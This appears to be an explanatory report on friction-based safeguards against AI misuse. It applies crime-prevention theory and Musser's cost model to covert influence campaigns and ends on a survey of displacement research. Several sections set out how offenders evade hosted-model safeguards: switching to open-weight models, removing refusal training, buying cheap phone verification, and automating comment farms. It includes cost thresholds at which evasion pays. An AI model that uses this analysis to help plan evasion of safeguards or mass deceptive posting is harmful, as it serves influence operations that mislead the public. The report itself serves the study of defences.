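# Raising the Cost of AI Misuse: When Partial Safeguards Reduce Abuse and When They Displace It

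## What friction-based safeguards are and how crime prevention describes them

A friction-based safeguard is a measure that makes the misuse of an AI system costlier, slower or riskier without making it impossible. Companies that run chatbots and image generators depend on such measures, training their models to refuse some requests, capping how much one account can do, and closing accounts that look abusive. "Misuse" here means "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes" (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023, *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*), which excludes accidents and incompetence. An offender is anyone who uses or tries to use an AI system for abuse, whether or not the act is a crime. Much of the vocabulary comes from criminology, because criminologists have spent half a century studying how better locks affect theft, which is a closely related problem.

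### Stopping misuse and making it expensive

Suppose four people want 10,000 short comments against a trade bill, each in the voice of a different voter, to post on social media. They open an account with a commercial chatbot and ask for all of them. The chatbot refuses. They spend an afternoon trying other requests and get some usable comments, but then the account hits its daily cap. A second account would double the allowance, but the provider requires a phone number for every new account, so they have to find one. A week later, the provider's monitoring team notices the pattern and closes both accounts.

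The team can still get its comments by opening more accounts, using another company's model, or writing them itself. But the campaign now takes more time and money and is more likely to be exposed. By contrast, a company that keeps a model entirely in-house prevents outsiders from misusing it unless someone steals it.

Whether a barrier prevents misuse or only makes it harder depends on whether one counts accounts, requests or whole campaigns. A ban permanently stops an account but only slows the team using it, and a refusal ends one request without ending the campaign. So a provider's statement that it "blocked" some misuse means little until one knows what it blocked. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Levels of Friction*, an essay mostly about law and policy, places friction on a scale from automatic to physically impossible, and adds that relative friction matters as well as absolute friction. The four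 people above will compare the chatbot with whatever else they could use. Some developers describe their aim in similarly modest terms. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims to make access to dangerous capabilities "difficult or unappealing" for those who would misuse them.

Real cases resemble this example. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company had banned. The operators had used the model to produce English comments and cartoons about American tariffs and technology policy. They had also requested large batches of short comments in Chinese, often specifying the quantity, a character limit and a colloquial tone. Most of the posts that OpenAI traced drew little or no visible engagement. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a similar case in which accounts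 linked to Rybar, a Russia-origin network, generated batches of comments that then appeared on X and Telegram.

### What each safeguard costs an offender

Refusals and output filters make misuse take more effort, because some of an offender's attempts fail. The provider trains the model to decline certain requests, and may add classifiers, which are separate programs that check the request, the answer or both, and block what looks harmful. For political comments the added effort is often small, because a single comment against a tariff looks like any voter's opinion. The abuse lies in the number of comments and the false names on them, which a filter can't detect by checking one answer at a time. Anderljung and Hazell likewise note that targeted phishing emails are hard to tell from ordinary marketing.

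Rate limits cap the requests an account can make in a given period, so a campaign that exceeds the cap needs more time or more accounts. If a campaign needs *N* comments and the cap allows *L* per account per day, *A* accounts finish in *N*/(*L* × *A*) days. With a cap of 200, one account takes 50 days to produce the 10,000 comments, and ten accounts take five. How much a cap slows a campaign therefore depends on how hard it is to get more accounts.

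Identity checks make accounts scarce. The provider may ask for a phone number, a payment card or an official document, a practice that banks call "know your customer". These checks cost the offender money and make them easier to identify, since a real number or card can be traced to a person.

Monitoring and bans increase the offender's risk. Staff and software look for suspicious patterns across many requests, and the offender stands to lose the account and whatever it cost to set up. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer might escalate from a temporary suspension to a warning and then a ban, with a human review and a report to the authorities in egregious cases. Bans and identity checks reinforce each other, because bans increase the number of accounts an offender needs and identity checks raise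 the price of each one. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the provider catches an account after 500 comments on average, a campaign of 10,000 comments needs 20 accounts. These would cost 20 dollars in total at one dollar each, and 1,000 dollars at 50 dollars each. Banning accounts quickly therefore achieves very little if new ones are free.

Under restricted access, the provider opens a capability only to vetted groups of users or only for approved purposes, and everyone else must apply or go without. The delay and scrutiny are friction for applicants who could pass the vetting, but the restriction is close to prevention for those who never could, at least for that model.

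Clymer and colleagues measure most of these burdens in time. The developer pays a red team to test the safeguards by trying to get harmful requests answered, and records the hours this takes. Testers who would have lost an account keep it, but the developer adds a time penalty set in advance by a separate test of the identity checks. The developer then compares the total with an estimate of how long a novice would be willing to persist. This is useful because it makes different kinds of safeguards comparable, but it also treats the risk of being identified as a delay, and offenders may not see the two as alike. POP Center's *Step 40*, part of a guide to problem-oriented policing, reports from interviews that offenders worry more about getting caught than about the punishment.

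### Hosted and open-weight models

Nearly everything above assumes that users can reach the model only through its provider. This is true of a hosted model, which runs on the provider's servers and receives every request through them. An open-weight model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, are public, so anyone can download the model and run it without the developer's monitoring. The developer then can't close a user's account, enforce a usage cap or read logs.

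Open-weight models keep their refusal training, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, find that users can remove the safeguards of these models much more easily than those of closed ones. Anderljung and Hazell note that removing them has sometimes taken trivial effort. A company that finds a weakness in its hosted model can also correct it for all users at once, but it cannot recall open weights that people have already copied, or make those people install a better version.

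Some friction remains. Many people lack the skill or motive to strip out safeguards, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Removing a model from the sites that distribute it is a significant barrier to casual offenders, though not to determined ones. Developers can also filter harmful material out of the training data, so that the model never learns some of what an offender would want from it. And an offender who rents computing power to run a downloaded model may have to pass the cloud company's customer checks.

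The distinction matters more when the abuse requires a more capable model. Bengio and colleagues put the leading open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. That gap may matter a lot for hard tasks, but it hardly matters for writing short political comments. Anderljung and Hazell recount that in 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an open-weight model that is primitive by present standards, to send 1,001 comments to the state of Idaho about its Medicaid programme. Officials took the comments seriously until the student revealed their source.

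### Three ideas from criminology

The rational choice perspective holds that offenders act for a purpose and weigh, however briefly, the benefits of an offence against its drawbacks. In *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, Felson and Clarke (1998) describe an offender who has poor information and considers only a few benefits and risks at a time, mostly the immediate ones. They also insist on looking at narrow types of offence. A joyrider, a thief who strips cars for parts and a man who just wants to get home all steal cars, but they choose different cars and different locks will stop them. By the same reasoning, "AI misuse" is too broad a category to say what deters it. The perspective suits an organised comment farm well but is less suited to some online abuse, such as the insults and threats that grow out of a heated argument, an example that Ife, Davies and colleagues (2019) use to mark its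 limits in *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime*.

Routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed in 1979 in *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends*, focuses on the circumstances of crime rather than on the offender. It holds that most predatory crimes require a likely offender and a suitable target to meet in space and time, with no capable guardian present. A guardian can be anyone whose presence deters the crime, such as a neighbour at home. Crime can therefore rise with no increase in the number or malice of offenders. Felson and Clarke give the example that the weight of the smallest television on sale each year was the best predictor of annual burglary rates. On this view, text generation that costs next to nothing could increase abuse as lighter televisions increased burglary, by making the offence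 easier to commit.

The theory needs adjusting before it fits AI. The chatbot is usually the offender's tool, while the target is the public, or the platform where the comments appear. Ife and colleagues argue that software can be a guardian, and a provider's monitoring system is a fair example. The idea of space is harder to apply, because some theorists hold that all points online are at zero distance from one another. Ife and colleagues think this goes too far, since people still keep to the services they know, but they accept that moving an operation online often takes almost no effort. That makes displacement, the shift of abuse to another tool, target or method, a more pressing worry for AI misuse than for burglary.

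Situational crime prevention, the practical programme that goes with these theories, tries to change the setting of an offence rather than the offender's character. Clarke, in a 2012 retrospective, traces it to work he and colleagues began at the British Home Office in the early 1970s, when criminologists generally looked for the causes of crime in upbringing and social conditions. One reviewer dismissed the idea in 1976 and predicted that it would not catch on. By 1998 Felson and Clarke had given it four aims, which were to increase the effort and risk of offending and to reduce its rewards and excuses. A fifth, reducing provocations, came from the psychologist Richard Wortley, who had noticed that crowding and rude treatment set off violence in prisons and pubs. The chart *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention* lists five techniques under each aim. Target hardening, which means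 making a target physically or technically harder to exploit, is only one of the 25.

| AI safeguard | Main aim | Nearest technique in the chart | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and output filters | More effort | Control tools and weapons ("smart" guns) | The same tool serves lawful users, and one harmful request can look like theirs |
| Rate limits | More effort | No close match | They limit the volume of abuse and leave the single act alone |
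| Identity checks | More risk | Reduce anonymity (taxi driver IDs) | Exposure means little to an offender whom no court can reach |
| Monitoring and bans | More risk | Strengthen formal surveillance (security guards) | The usual loss is an account, which may be cheap |
| Restricted access for vetted users | More effort | Control access to facilities (electronic card access) | For those who fail the vetting it works as prevention |

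People often describe refusals as target hardening, which is accurate when the AI system itself is under attack. The term is slightly off for the comment campaign, because the provider hardens the tool and leaves the target as vulnerable as before. Rate limits fit the chart least well. It grew out of offences that people commit one at a time, like a burglary or a pub fight, and has no obvious place for a measure that allows an act but limits how often someone can repeat it. A cap could equally be listed under "less reward", since it reduces what each account yields.

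All five safeguards fall under effort or risk. Providers can also reduce excuses by publishing a usage policy, which serves the same purpose as the chart's "harassment codes". But rewards and provocations arise mostly where the content ends up, in places that other organisations control. Ife and colleagues' example of reducing provocations online is removing abusive material quickly, which is a job for a social media company.

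### The Misuse Chain

Anderljung and Hazell, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, divide misuse into three stages, which they call the Misuse Chain. An offender acquires the necessary capabilities, the misuse causes harm, and others respond. Their shorter summary, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, uses sexual deepfakes as an example. A developer can stop its image generator from producing sexual images, a platform can find the fakes and keep people from sharing them, and the law can punish whoever made them.

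All the safeguards in the table act mainly at the capability stage, where they cover only part of what an offender needs. The comment team also needs social media accounts that look authentic. A platform could make these harder or more expensive to get by asking for identification or a small subscription fee, two options that Anderljung and Hazell mention. Either would work just as well against comments from an open-weight model or from paid writers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) gives some support for considering safeguards outside the model. The company finds that threat actors typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different AI models at different points in an operation. In the tariff campaign, X appears to have suspended some of the connected accounts independently of OpenAI's work.

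Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to intervene at later stages, where more of the context is visible and a measure is less likely to obstruct legitimate users. They would restrict capabilities when the potential harm is great, when later measures are not enough on their own, or when the restriction can be narrow. The student behind the Idaho comments used an open-weight model, so none of the provider-side safeguards applied. Partly in response to those comments, the US government's portal for public comments added CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to distinguish people from programs. These are also a form of friction, and they affect bulk senders regardless of which model wrote the text.

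## How added cost changes an offender's choice

The four people who want comments against the trade bill will use the chatbot as long as it takes less money and effort than any other method. Part of a method's cost is fixed, meaning it stays the same however many comments they produce, such as a day spent learning to run a downloaded model. The rest is marginal cost, the cost of producing one more comment. Their fallback is the best alternative once the chatbot becomes too costly, perhaps another model or writing the comments themselves.

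Suppose the whole batch would cost the team $100 with the chatbot, $130 with an open-weight model and $400 by hand, counting their time as money. If refusals and bans add $20, the chatbot costs $120 and the team keeps using it. If safeguards add $200, the team switches to the open-weight model and ends up only $30 worse off. More generally, let *T* be the cost of the campaign with an unprotected tool, *S* the cost that safeguards add, and *F* the cost of the fallback. The offender pays *T* + *S* or *F*, whichever is smaller, so the extra cost is *S* or *F* − *T*, whichever is smaller. However strict the safeguards are, they can't add more than *F* − *T* to the offender's costs. A provider can raise that limit only if the fallback also becomes more expensive, for example because other providers adopt similar safeguards.

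Whether the extra $30 prevents any abuse depends on what the comments are worth to the team. If they are worth $1,000, the team switches and runs the campaign anyway. If they are worth $110, it gives up. In the second case the team is a marginal offender, one for whom a small rise in cost is enough to stop or change the plan. With these numbers, even perfect safeguards on the chatbot stop only the campaigns worth between $100 and $130 to the people behind them.

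There may be many marginal offenders. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* recounts a 2023 prediction by researchers at Georgetown University, OpenAI and Stanford that generative AI would increase the number of actors running influence operations, which are organised, covert attempts to sway opinion, often through fake accounts. Anyone who starts running these operations only because AI has made text easier to produce is almost by definition a marginal offender.

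### Musser's cost model

In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023), then at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimates the costs for a propagandist who needs a large number of short social media posts. The propagandist can pay people to write them, use a hosted language model that the provider monitors, or run an open-weight model that nobody monitors. The analysis covers only the cost of producing the text, and leaves out fake accounts and distribution, which may cost more for some operations.

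Human writing is the simplest case. If an author earns *w* dollars an hour and writes *L* posts an hour, each post costs

*w*/*L*

With a language model, a person prompts it and reviews the drafts. Reviewing is faster than writing by a factor α, so the person gets through α*L* drafts an hour, and the labour for each draft costs *w*/(α*L*). Generating the draft costs a further *IC*, the inference cost, which is the price of running the model once. Only a proportion *p* of the drafts are good enough to post, so each usable post takes 1/*p* drafts on average and costs

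(*w*/(α*L*) + *IC*)/*p*

Monitoring adds one more term. Each draft carries a probability λ that the provider detects the misuse and closes the account. The propagandist then pays a penalty *P*, mostly staff time spent on getting a new account, and carries on. The expected penalty is *P*λ per draft, or *P*λ/*p* per usable post, since the provider also sees the drafts that the propagandist throws away. The full cost of a usable post from a hosted model is therefore

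(*w*/(α*L*) + *IC* + *P*λ)/*p*

The same formula applies to an open-weight model, but without *P*λ and with the model's own value of *p*. If the propagandist must pay a fixed cost *FC* to set up or adapt the model, this adds *FC*/*n* to the cost of each post in a campaign of *n* posts.

Most providers' safeguards affect a term in this formula. Refusals lower *p*, identity checks raise *P*, and better monitoring raises λ. Musser does not analyse rate limits but notes that they could be modelled like bans, by multiplying the cost of getting another account by how often the propagandist needs one.

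| Symbol | Meaning | Range | Midpoint | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w* | Hourly wage | $1.41–9.53 | $5.47 | Job adverts and press reports on Russian operations |
| *L* | Posts written per hour | 5–25 | 15 | Reported quotas at the same operations |
| α | Speed of reviewing relative to writing | 2–10 | 6 | Programmers using code-completion tools |
| *IC* | Cost of generating one draft | $0.0006–0.024 | about $0.01 | Prices of commercial models in June 2023 |
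| *P* | Cost of each detection | 0.5–2 hours' wages | $6.84 | Musser's own assumption |
| *p* | Share of drafts that are usable | 0–1 | none | Left free |
| λ | Chance of detection per draft | 0–1 | none | Left free |

The evidence behind these ranges is thin, as Musser acknowledges. The top of the wage range comes from adverts that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll factory", posted in 2014 and 2015. The bottom comes from a reporter for the St Petersburg outlet *Fontanka* who successfully applied for a job at a similar organisation in 2022. Staff there had to write 200 comments a shift, or 20 to 25 an hour, while an older report on the Agency gave a quota of five or six tweets an hour. For α, Musser used figures from software development, because studies of AI and office work did not report how many of the model's suggestions people rejected. The inference cost assumes a post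 of about 40 tokens, the fragments of text by which providers charge, with a generous margin for anyone running a model on their own machines. Musser describes the penalty of half an hour to two hours as "perhaps generously" high.

Because the ranges are so wide, Musser drew 10,000 random combinations of values and reported the averages, which differ somewhat from the results calculated from the midpoints. For instance, a human-written post costs $0.44 on average, but dividing the midpoint wage by the midpoint output gives $0.36. The average is higher because a few cases combine a high wage with a very slow author.

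### When a language model pays off, and when monitoring cancels the saving

A language model beats human authors when its cost per usable post is below *w*/*L*. Rearranged, and with no monitoring, that condition is

*p* > 1/α + *IC* × *L*/*w*

Inference is cheap compared with labour, so the share of drafts that must be usable for a model to cost less than human writers depends almost entirely on 1/α. Here α is the number of drafts a person can review in the time it takes to write one post. If α is six, roughly one draft in six must be usable. The midpoints give a threshold of 19%. Across all the random combinations, the average is about 25%, with a 95% range of 12% to 51%. This threshold is low, so a provider would have to make its model refuse or fail most of the time before people became cheaper.

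A model whose drafts are usable 75% of the time saves the propagandist about $3 million on average over a campaign of 10 million posts, with a 95% range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. Campaigns of that size exist. From data that Twitter released on state-linked networks up to 2021, Musser estimates about 17 million posts each for Serbia and Saudi Arabia and 15 million for Turkey. Some of these campaigns were already heavily automated.

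The detection rate determines how much monitoring can reduce the propagandist's saving. When the chance of detection is below about 0.1% per draft, bans are so rare that they hardly affect the propagandist's decision. Between 0.1% and 1%, the costs become noticeable. At some point between 1% and 10%, they cancel the entire saving, and the propagandist goes back to human authors. For a model that is usable 75% of the time, this happens at about 4% on average, with a 95% range of 0.9% to 12%. In CSET's *How Much Money Could Large Language Models Save Propagandists*, a plain-language summary of the paper, Musser concedes that a detection rate of 10% would be extremely hard to achieve.

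All of this assumes that human labour is the only fallback. When there is also an open-weight model that works well enough to beat human authors, the propagandist stays with the hosted model only as long as

*P*λ < (*w*/(α*L*) + *IC*) × (*p*₁ − *p*₂)/*p*₂

where *p*₁ is the usable share for the hosted model and *p*₂ for the open-weight one. This is the paper's inequality 4. The left side is what monitoring costs per draft. The right side is the cost of producing and reviewing a draft, multiplied by the hosted model's advantage in quality. If the hosted model is no better, the right side is zero or negative, and any monitoring at all is a reason to leave.

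### A campaign of 10 million posts

At the midpoints, a human-written post costs $5.47/15, or 36.5 cents, so 10 million posts cost $3.65 million. With a hosted model, each draft costs 6.1 cents in labour and 1 cent in inference. If 75% of drafts are usable (*p* = 0.75), that comes to 9.4 cents per usable post, or $944,000 for the campaign. The difference of $2.7 million is the most that monitoring can add to the propagandist's costs when human labour is the fallback. To add that much, the provider would have to close an account after every 34 drafts or so, a detection rate of 3%, and the propagandist would go through nearly 400,000 accounts.

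An open-weight model whose output is usable 70% of the time gives the propagandist another option. Its posts cost 10.1 cents each and the campaign $1.01 million, about $67,000 more than with the hosted model. The most that monitoring can add to the campaign's cost therefore falls from $2.7 million, which would almost quadruple it, to $67,000, an increase of 7%. The propagandist also switches at a much lower ban rate, about one per 1,350 drafts (0.07%), which would hardly matter to someone whose only alternative is to hire writers. Weak monitoring can therefore drive a large operation off a hosted model without adding much to its costs.

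Musser's own figure for this second case is far higher. The paper's sensitivity analysis puts the maximum cost, with a hosted model at 75% and an open-weight one at 70%, at $740,000, with a 95% range of $44,000 to $3.0 million. That does not follow from inequality 4. When the two sides of the inequality are equal, the extra cost of the campaign is

*n* × (*w*/(α*L*) + *IC*) × (1/*p*₂ − 1/*p*₁)

which averages about $96,000 over Musser's ranges. Even the most extreme combination, with the highest wage, the slowest author, the smallest gain from reviewing and the highest inference cost, gives only $930,000. No draw from those ranges could produce $3.0 million. At the midpoints, the open-weight model would have to be usable only about 42% of the time for the ceiling to reach $740,000.

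The figure also conflicts with an estimate earlier in the same paper, where Musser puts the ceiling at under $250,000 when the open-weight model performs 90% as well as the hosted one. That estimate fits the inequality. A model at 70% performs 93% as well as one at 75%, so the ceiling should be even lower. The paper's code is public, so it should be possible to find where the larger number came from. The mismatch doesn't damage Musser's argument that open-weight alternatives sharply limit what monitoring can cost a propagandist, because the recomputed figure makes that limit tighter.

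### The same campaign at 2026 prices

Musser used GPT-4's 2023 price, which came to $0.0024 for a 40-token post. On OpenAI's September 2026 price list, the small model GPT-6 Luna costs 50 cents per million output tokens, or $0.00002 a post, about 1/120 of the GPT-4 figure. The price of the best models has fallen much less. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40 per million output tokens, which comes to $0.0016 a post.

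List prices slightly understate the bill, since the user also pays for the prompt and for any text the model produces while reasoning, so a measured figure is safer. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a study of what AI-written misinformation costs to produce and to check, found that the cheapest models it tested generated a whole article for about a tenth of a cent. A short post should not cost more than that, so *IC* = $0.001 is a cautious value for 2026. It is a tenth of Musser's midpoint. The table keeps all other values the same, including the 10 million usable posts.

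| Case | Cost with hosted model, no monitoring | Most that monitoring can add, human fallback | Most that monitoring can add, open-weight fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 midpoints, with human review | $944,000 | $2.7 million | $67,000 |
| 2026 prices, with human review | $824,000 | $2.8 million | $59,000 |
| 2026 prices, no human review | $13,000 | $3.6 million | $950 |

As long as people review every draft, a tenfold fall in the price of the model changes very little, because wages make up most of the cost. Better models make a bigger difference. If, to use invented numbers, 98% of the hosted model's drafts and 95% of the open-weight model's were usable, the ceiling with review would drop to about $20,000, because so few drafts would be wasted that it would hardly matter which model the propagandist used.

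The cost comparison is very different without reviewers. In 2023 Musser thought most operators would be unlikely to run a fully automated campaign, though it could work when the aim was only to distract. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) tested small open-weight models that run on an operator's own hardware, and concluded that fully automated production of influence content was within reach. Without review, the whole campaign costs about as much as 2,400 hours of work at Musser's midpoint wage. The open-weight fallback costs only $950 more, or $19 more at the list price of GPT-6 Luna. At the Luna price, the third ban would already have cost the propagandist more than switching.

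So Musser's central conclusion still holds at the new prices, and is much stronger without review, but the 25% threshold no longer applies. That threshold came from the labour of sorting good drafts from bad. Without that sorting, the formula would count a model as worthwhile even if only one post in 300 were usable. This is hardly realistic, because the other 299 would also appear online and could embarrass or expose the operation, a risk the formula leaves out. An operator who cares about exposure will keep some reviewers, so the $950 should be read as a lower limit.

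### What a ban costs

The detection rates depend on *P*, but the two ceilings do not, because a higher penalty just means that fewer bans are needed to reach them. Musser's assumed value of *P* may be too high. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports what vendors charge to pass the phone check for a new account on more than 500 social media and commercial platforms. In the year to July 2025, the average was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo ID. These services don't always work. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large provider's service succeeded 21% of the time and another's over 90%. Even at the lower rate, a working verification at the average American price would cost little more than a dollar.

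Part of this expense is also a fixed cost that the offender can spread across accounts. *Identity Amortization* (2026) points out that one phone number can serve several accounts, so an estimate that charges each account the full price of a number will be too high. Some accounts need no number. OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* states that the company requires phone verification before a customer generates their first API key, but no longer requires it to open an account or use ChatGPT.

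If a ban costs the propagandist one dollar in total, the provider in the worked example would have to catch about one draft in five, instead of one in 34, before human authors became cheaper. Musser's range of 1% to 10% therefore holds only where replacing an account takes real work. However, the formula treats each ban as a separate event. The penalty is much larger if the provider closes every account linked to the one it found, or if it passes its findings to a social media company, which can remove the fake profiles as well.

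### Do offenders choose like this?

In Musser's model, the propagandist knows what every option costs, picks the cheapest and can switch at no cost. Felson and Clarke pointed out that few real offenders are this well informed or thorough. Musser also doubts that propagandists optimise. They may be satisficers, who settle for the first option that is good enough.

Musser infers from the history of deepfakes that ease of use may affect propagandists' decisions more than improvements in what the technology can do. In 2018 some analysts expected a wave of faked Russian video and images. The technology existed, but for years it apparently played only a minor part in Russian operations. AI-generated images became common in disinformation only when text-to-image tools made them easy to produce.

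Musser's other example is from April 2023, when networks of Twitter accounts posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, apparently by mistake. By Musser's calculations, even fairly small campaigns should have switched to an adapted open-weight model, yet these operators were still using the hosted one. The mistake also counts against Musser's view that human review was the normal case, because at least some operators had evidently posted the messages without reading them.

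Organisations have their own reasons for not choosing the cheapest tool. According to research that Musser cites, much Chinese government propaganda comes from a diffuse set of officials with no central direction. None of them would gain much from an investment that makes the whole system cheaper, and a department whose budget depends on its headcount might prefer not to save labour. Private firms that sell disinformation are under more pressure to cut costs, and their customers don't need to know the options themselves. Public contracts show that states paid such firms at least $60 million between January 2019 and November 2020.

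Switching has become easier since Musser wrote. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, describes models as close to a commodity for programmers, who can change from one to another with a toggle or by editing a line of text. Offenders also no longer need their own hardware to use an open-weight model. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists the company's V4 Flash at $0.66 to $1.32 per million output tokens, depending on the time of day, and Doubleword, a separate hosting company, sells access to the same weights for $0.18. Hosts can monitor their customers too, but an offender banned by one host can use the same model through another. Woolf is writing about legitimate developers, and a propaganda office may have nobody with their skills, but even a clumsy switch is cheap for a large operation. If 20 employees each lost a full week to learning a new tool, the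 lost time would cost about $4,400 at Musser's midpoint wage, in a campaign with a total cost of more than $900,000. If such an operation stays with a monitored model for long, habit or ignorance explains it better than the cost of switching.

Fixed costs matter far more to small campaigns. Musser uses $600 as the cost of adapting an open-weight model to a task, based on an academic project from 2023. Spread over 10 million posts, that is negligible. For the team that wants 10,000 comments, the open-weight model at 70% costs only $67 more than the hosted one in labour and inference, but the $600 brings the gap to $667, on a campaign that costs $944. The team would therefore tolerate about ten times as many bans per draft as the large operation before switching. For a fine-tuned model that performs as well as a hosted one with a detection rate of 0.1%, Musser estimates that monitored use is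 cheaper below roughly 130,000 drafts. Some hosts now sell ready-to-use open-weight models, which has presumably lowered this barrier for anyone who can do without the adaptation.

Training a new model would pay off only after about 410 million posts, assuming it cost $4.6 million, Musser's figure for the original training of GPT-3. Hardly any state therefore has an economic reason to train one for propaganda alone.

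An offender's costs can also exceed the ceiling of *F* − *T* if they don't know in advance how much trouble the safeguards will cause. They may lose several days to refusals and bans and then pay for the fallback as well. Musser suggests that a propagandist whose first attempts fail might give up on language models, which would leave human labour as the fallback and restore the higher ceiling. This is speculation, but it would explain how safeguards that seem almost worthless under the formula could still affect inexperienced offenders.

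Musser's analysis also assumes that the propagandist has already decided on 10 million posts and is only looking for the cheapest way to produce them. The formula therefore gives the cost that a safeguard imposes, but not how much abuse it prevents. Estimating that would require knowing what the posts are worth to the people who order them. Musser notes that propagandists themselves find this very hard to judge, since a campaign's effects on political attitudes are difficult to measure and may be small. A state agency with a fixed budget might respond to a 7% rise in costs by posting slightly less, or not respond at all. A few people acting on a grievance in their spare time, by contrast, may give up if their account is closed.

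## Displacement and diffusion of benefits in crime prevention research

People who run into a safeguard may put up with the added difficulty, switch to something else or give up. Criminologists have studied this choice since at least 1976, when Thomas Reppetto set out the ways crime can move after it becomes harder to commit. They call this movement displacement. Most of their evidence concerns burglary, vandalism, car theft and street crime. Much of it suggests that blocked crime moves less than people tend to assume, but a very large experiment in Bogotá suggests otherwise. Researchers know most about crime moving from one street to the next, the kind of displacement that least resembles AI misuse.

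### The displacement objection

Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, call displacement the principal theoretical criticism of measures that reduce opportunities for crime. For the team that wants 10,000 comments on a trade bill, the criticism amounts to this:

1. The team wants the comments as much after the safeguard as before it.
2. Something else will serve about as well as the chatbot.
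3. The team knows of this alternative.
4. Switching costs little.
5. So the team switches, and the safeguard prevents nothing.

On cost, the objection assumes that the comments are worth more to the team than the fallback costs, and that the fallback costs hardly more than the chatbot did. A safeguard prevents nothing only if all four premises hold for every offender. If any premise fails for some offenders, the safeguard stops some of the abuse, and the dispute is about how much.

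The idea that motivation stays the same comes from theories that explain crime by the offender's disposition. These theories imply that a better lock changes where crime happens but not how much of it there is, because the total depends on how many people are inclined to commit it. Clarke and Weisburd cite two cases that such theories explain poorly. Motorcycle thefts in Germany fell after a law required riders to wear helmets, and thieves did not turn to cars or bicycles in any substantial number. In England and Wales, suicides by household gas ended once the supply was no longer toxic, with no substantial shift to other methods. Although criminologists do not usually study suicide, it is a hard test of the idea that motivation stays the same, because one might expect such a strong motive to outlast the loss of one method.

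Burglars' own accounts are more mixed. For *Constraints to Burglary*, Bennett and Wright (1984) interviewed 128 people convicted of burgling homes, recruited through prisons and other institutions in southern England. Only 43% said they would look for another opportunity when something prevented an offence. Some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day. According to UNC Charlotte's *Through the eyes of a burglar*, 60% of the burglars in a later survey said they would seek another target if the first had an alarm, and those who planned carefully were especially likely to do so. Both figures are self-reports, not direct measures of displacement, and a burglar who gives up for the day may offend later in the week. Still, the answers are evidence against the belief that nearly all burglars move on to another target.

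Some offenders are much more committed to crime than others. After street closures and intensive policing at a London prostitution market, researchers found little sign that the women had moved to other areas. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* explains that many had taken up the trade only because it was an easy way to make money, and left when it stopped being easy. According to the same guide, career criminals and people who steal to pay for an addiction can be expected to keep offending.

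Whether an adequate alternative exists depends on what the offender wanted. Clarke and Weisburd suggest that, for a motorcycle thief, a car is less thrilling and generally harder to steal, and a bicycle is a poorer means of transport. When New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, crime at the machines fell, and there was no evidence that the robbers started robbing banks instead. The comment team, however, can replace a hosted model with an open-weight one at little extra cost, on Musser's figures. The premise that offenders have an adequate alternative therefore holds far better for mass-produced text than for most street crime.

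Displacement also depends on offenders knowing about alternatives. They know the streets near their homes, workplaces and friends best, and they tend to stick to methods they learned from associates. Criminologists therefore expect displacement to become less likely with distance from the original location, a pattern they call familiarity decay. Professional offenders can learn faster, though. Clarke and Weisburd describe a wave of cheque fraud in Toronto and Quebec between 1978 and 1981, which began after banks relaxed their rules for cashing cheques. A few small teams, most of them already living off credit-card fraud, noticed the opportunity at about the same time.

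Switching is harder for some offenders than for others. Street drug dealers who lose a corner may find that rivals control the next one, so moving is dangerous. Drunk drivers can switch more easily. In *Place-based interventions at scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) cite an experiment in India in which drunk drivers avoided police checkpoints by taking other routes. Even offenders who do switch may need time to find new targets or learn a new method, and they commit fewer crimes in the meantime. When Bowers, Johnson and Hirschfield evaluated a scheme that restricted access to the backs of houses, they found that burglars increasingly got in at the front, but only after a while, and burglary in the area still fell substantially.

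The criminologist Nick Tilley argues against total displacement. If someone removed every lock, guard and alarm in a country, crime would surely rise, so existing security must be preventing some of it. This argument is convincing for security as a whole but weaker for any single measure, because a householder who adds a lock leaves the neighbours' doors as they were. An AI provider that tightens its safeguards alone is in much the same position.

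### Forms of displacement

Marchment's review for CREST, a British research centre on security threats, distinguishes six forms of displacement. The table gives an example of each from crime prevention and a possible counterpart for the comment team.

| Form | Example from crime prevention | Counterpart in AI misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial (another place) | Offenders move to streets near a patrolled area | The team takes the same request to another company's chatbot |
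| Temporal (another time) | Offenders wait for a patrol that they expect to be temporary to end | The team pauses while a provider watches closely before an election |
| Target | After a scheme for marking household property, burglaries of homes fell and burglaries of businesses rose | The team leaves a comment portal that has added CAPTCHAs for one that has not |
| Tactical (another method) | Pirates changed their tactics when guardianship at sea increased | The team runs an open-weight model or pays writers |
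| Functional (another type of offence) | After homes got burglary security devices, robbery and thefts of vehicles and bicycles rose | The team gives up on fake comments and takes up phishing |
| Perpetrator (another offender) | After Rotterdam port tightened its security, port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking | The team closes down, and its client hires someone else |

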